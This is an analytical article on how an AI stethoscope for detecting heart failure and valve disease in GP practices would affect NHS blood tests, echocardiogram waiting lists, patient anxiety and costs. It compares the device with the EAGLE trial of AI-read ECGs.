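In the first column, the blood test spares 125 people a scan. Of these, 120 do not have heart failure. The other five do, but a misleading blood test result overrules a correct alert. Of the 175 people who go on to a scan, 95 have heart failure, so the share with the disease rises from a third of those tested to more than half of those scanned.

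The third assumption is the least certain. If only 20% of the people with false alerts had a raised level, the number of scans would fall from 175 to 135, and if 60% did, it would rise to 215. The true share depends on whom GPs examine. Older patients with several illnesses are more likely to have a raised level, whereas routine checks would include many younger, healthier people. In the last column, a share of 20% would reduce the scans from 655 to 375, still about four per diagnosis.

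Correct alerts also create work, because people diagnosed with heart failure need treatment, and a successful device would increase that work. NICE recommends an extended first consultation for people with a new diagnosis, then a second, if possible within two weeks. If the first takes place at the specialist assessment, the 95 patients need one more visit each, bringing the total to 270. People with a reduced ejection fraction should normally be offered four types of drug, some of which require blood tests after the first dose and after each dose increase. All patients with heart failure then need a review at least every six months.

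The table counts every test that follows an alert, including those a GP would have ordered anyway. If half of the 300 patients had symptoms that already justified an NT-proBNP test, the stethoscope would have added only 150 blood tests. Comparing test use in the trial's two groups could help to show what share of the tests the stethoscope added, but those figures are unpublished.

### Whether the NHS has room for more scans

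Most practices in the trial could have managed the blood tests. The American accuracy figures imply that 23% of examinations would produce a heart failure alert if 2% of patients had a reduced ejection fraction. That would be about 2,900 alerts across the trial, or 30 per practice over the year. The busiest practice, with around 2,500 examinations, would have had about 570. If the specificity was above 90%, as the reader's comment on StatsChat suggested, there would be less than half as many alerts.

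Echocardiograms are harder to provide because each one needs a machine and a trained operator. At the end of June 2026, 164,213 people in England were waiting for one, according to NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026). Of these, 27.7%, or about 45,000, had waited at least six weeks, compared with a national standard of less than 1%.

The share waiting that long had fallen from 30.0% a year earlier, but the list had grown by 5.2%. Hospitals and other providers carried out 183,855 echocardiograms that month, 6.0% more than in June 2025 but only 1.2% more after adjustment for working days.

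The British Heart Foundation's *Record numbers waiting over six weeks for vital heart scans* reported that 3,238 people had waited more than six weeks in February 2020, just before the pandemic, and 64,962 in September 2021. The June 2026 figure is well below that peak but about 14 times the February 2020 figure.

By a rough calculation, if 1,000 practices each recorded 133 examinations a year with the stethoscope, the trial's average, alerts would lead to about 2,900 echocardiograms a month. Heart failure alerts would account for about 1,100 of these, under the assumptions above and with 2% of patients having a reduced ejection fraction. Valve alerts would account for the other 1,800, at the rate in the American study. The total would equal about 1.6% of the echocardiograms done in England in June 2026, slightly more than the past year's growth after the working-day adjustment.

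That estimate is probably too high. Many patients would have had a scan anyway, one scan can check both the heart's valves and its pumping, and the valve study's patients were older than most GP patients. But the estimate covers only part of the country and is based on the trial's low level of use. If GPs used the device as often as the investigators once hoped, the scanning load would be many times larger.

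Before the trial, only 10% of patients completed the heart failure pathway "to time and target", according to Kelshiker and colleagues. If the same rate applied to the 175 people referred in the illustration, about 18 would do so.

The 10% figure looks surprisingly low beside the national waiting list, where nearly three-quarters of people had been waiting less than six weeks for an echocardiogram. But the list shows how long people have waited so far, not their total wait for the scan. The NICE targets also cover the specialist assessment, and the sickest patients should have both the scan and the assessment within two weeks. The 10% may therefore reflect slow specialist clinics as much as slow scans.

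More alerts would not shorten either queue. The investigators described a "long and rarely completed pathway to diagnosis" in O'Hare's launch article for Imperial. The AI stethoscope can start that pathway sooner, but the patient still has to complete the rest of it. False alerts also take appointments from other people, including those whose doctors already have good reason to suspect heart failure. The NT-proBNP thresholds limit this harm by giving priority to people with very high levels.

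### Anxiety, costs and the £2,500 saving

The main harm to a patient from a false heart failure alert is probably worry while waiting for results. In the illustration, 120 of the 200 people with false alerts could stop worrying after the blood test, which took a couple of weeks in North West London when the trial began. The other 80 would then wait for a scan and a specialist. Even if the NHS met its six-week target, some would spend two months thinking they might have a serious heart condition.

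The researchers accepted that the device could cause unnecessary anxiety, but the protocol did not include a measure of it. Healthy days at home would not capture this anxiety, since someone can be at home and very worried, and the usability questionnaire was for clinicians rather than patients.

The investigators' financial case depends on diagnosing patients in the community instead of in hospital, which they estimated saves £2,500 per patient, or £2,400 in O'Hare's article. The estimate came from an earlier study by members of the same team, which matched patients diagnosed in hospital with similar patients diagnosed elsewhere. People whose heart failure is first diagnosed in an emergency may be sicker in ways that matching cannot correct, so some of the difference in cost could be due to their illness rather than the place of diagnosis.

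The illustration can show how many diagnoses would have to move for the saving to cover the false alerts. Assume, for round numbers, that a blood test costs £30, an echocardiogram £100 and a specialist assessment £200. These are not official NHS prices. The 200 false alerts would cost:

(200 × £30) + (80 × £100) + (80 × £200) = £30,000

The NHS would recover that amount if 12 of the 95 people with a confirmed diagnosis would otherwise have been diagnosed in hospital, at £2,500 each. That seems achievable because 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses follow an emergency admission.

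If GPs examined everybody, the 1,400 false alerts would cost £210,000 on the same assumptions, and 84 of the 95 diagnoses would have to move. That would be very hard, especially since many of those patients would already have a diagnosis. The cost and accuracy figures therefore both support using the device only in patients with suspected heart problems.

Neither calculation includes the cost of the stethoscopes, software, training or GPs' time. They also leave out the health benefits of earlier treatment, which could justify the device even if it saved no money.

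The £2,500 is only an estimate of what the NHS might save if the device moved a diagnosis from hospital to the community, and the trial did not find such a shift.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite more favourable economic evidence from a model in which using AI to read outpatients' ECGs saved money overall by finding weak hearts before symptoms appeared. But the model assessed a different test, so its result cannot replace the TRICORDER cost analysis.

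### What happened to scan numbers in the EAGLE trial

The EAGLE trial provides the best randomised evidence that an AI alert can help clinicians find more disease without a large increase in scans. Teams with the algorithm diagnosed more patients with a low ejection fraction (2.1% against 1.6%), but *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports no significant difference in the use of echocardiograms.

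This can happen if doctors order about the same number of scans but get better at choosing which patients to send. An alert can prompt a scan for a patient whose weak heart would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and a negative result may make a doctor less likely to scan someone at low risk.

The number of scans may also have risen by too little for the trial to detect, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out unnecessary scans. If each group had about half of the trial's 22,641 patients, a difference of 0.5 percentage points is about 57 extra diagnoses. At two scans per diagnosis, they would require only about 114 more scans, or one for every 100 patients.

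EAGLE's result may not apply to the AI stethoscope. Its algorithm read ECGs that clinicians had already ordered, so the number of ECGs limited the number of alerts. With the stethoscope, a GP can run a new test during any appointment. If practices had followed Kelshiker's early advice to use it on every adult, they would have tested many people whom nobody had considered sending for an ECG.

A hospital ECG also gives the algorithm more information because it has twelve leads. The same review gives an area under the curve of 0.93 for an algorithm that reads the full ECG and 0.85 for one that reads the stethoscope's. The area under the curve is the chance that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two figures come from different groups of patients, but the gap suggests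 that the stethoscope would give more false alerts for the same number of cases found.

EAGLE tested for one condition, whereas the stethoscope tests for three. Even if the stethoscope's heart failure alerts added few scans, its murmur alerts could add many because they can lead straight to an echocardiogram.

The NHS has the advantage of a blood test between a heart failure alert and a scan. If GPs follow the NICE thresholds closely, the increase in scans could be modest. But GPs with limited access to echocardiograms may already order few low-value scans, so avoiding those would offset fewer of the new ones.

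In a randomised trial in Nigeria, which Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues also describe, an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease compared with routine obstetric care. However, pregnant women in a country with few heart scanners are very different from a London GP's patients, and their review does not report how many scans the extra diagnoses required.

Researchers at Imperial are also working on the approach that EAGLE used. In September 2026, the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds* described a project they lead that uses AI to look for signs of heart failure and valve disease in routine ECGs. Such a tool would avoid the extra steps of a stethoscope recording, but patients with an alert would still need an echocardiogram.
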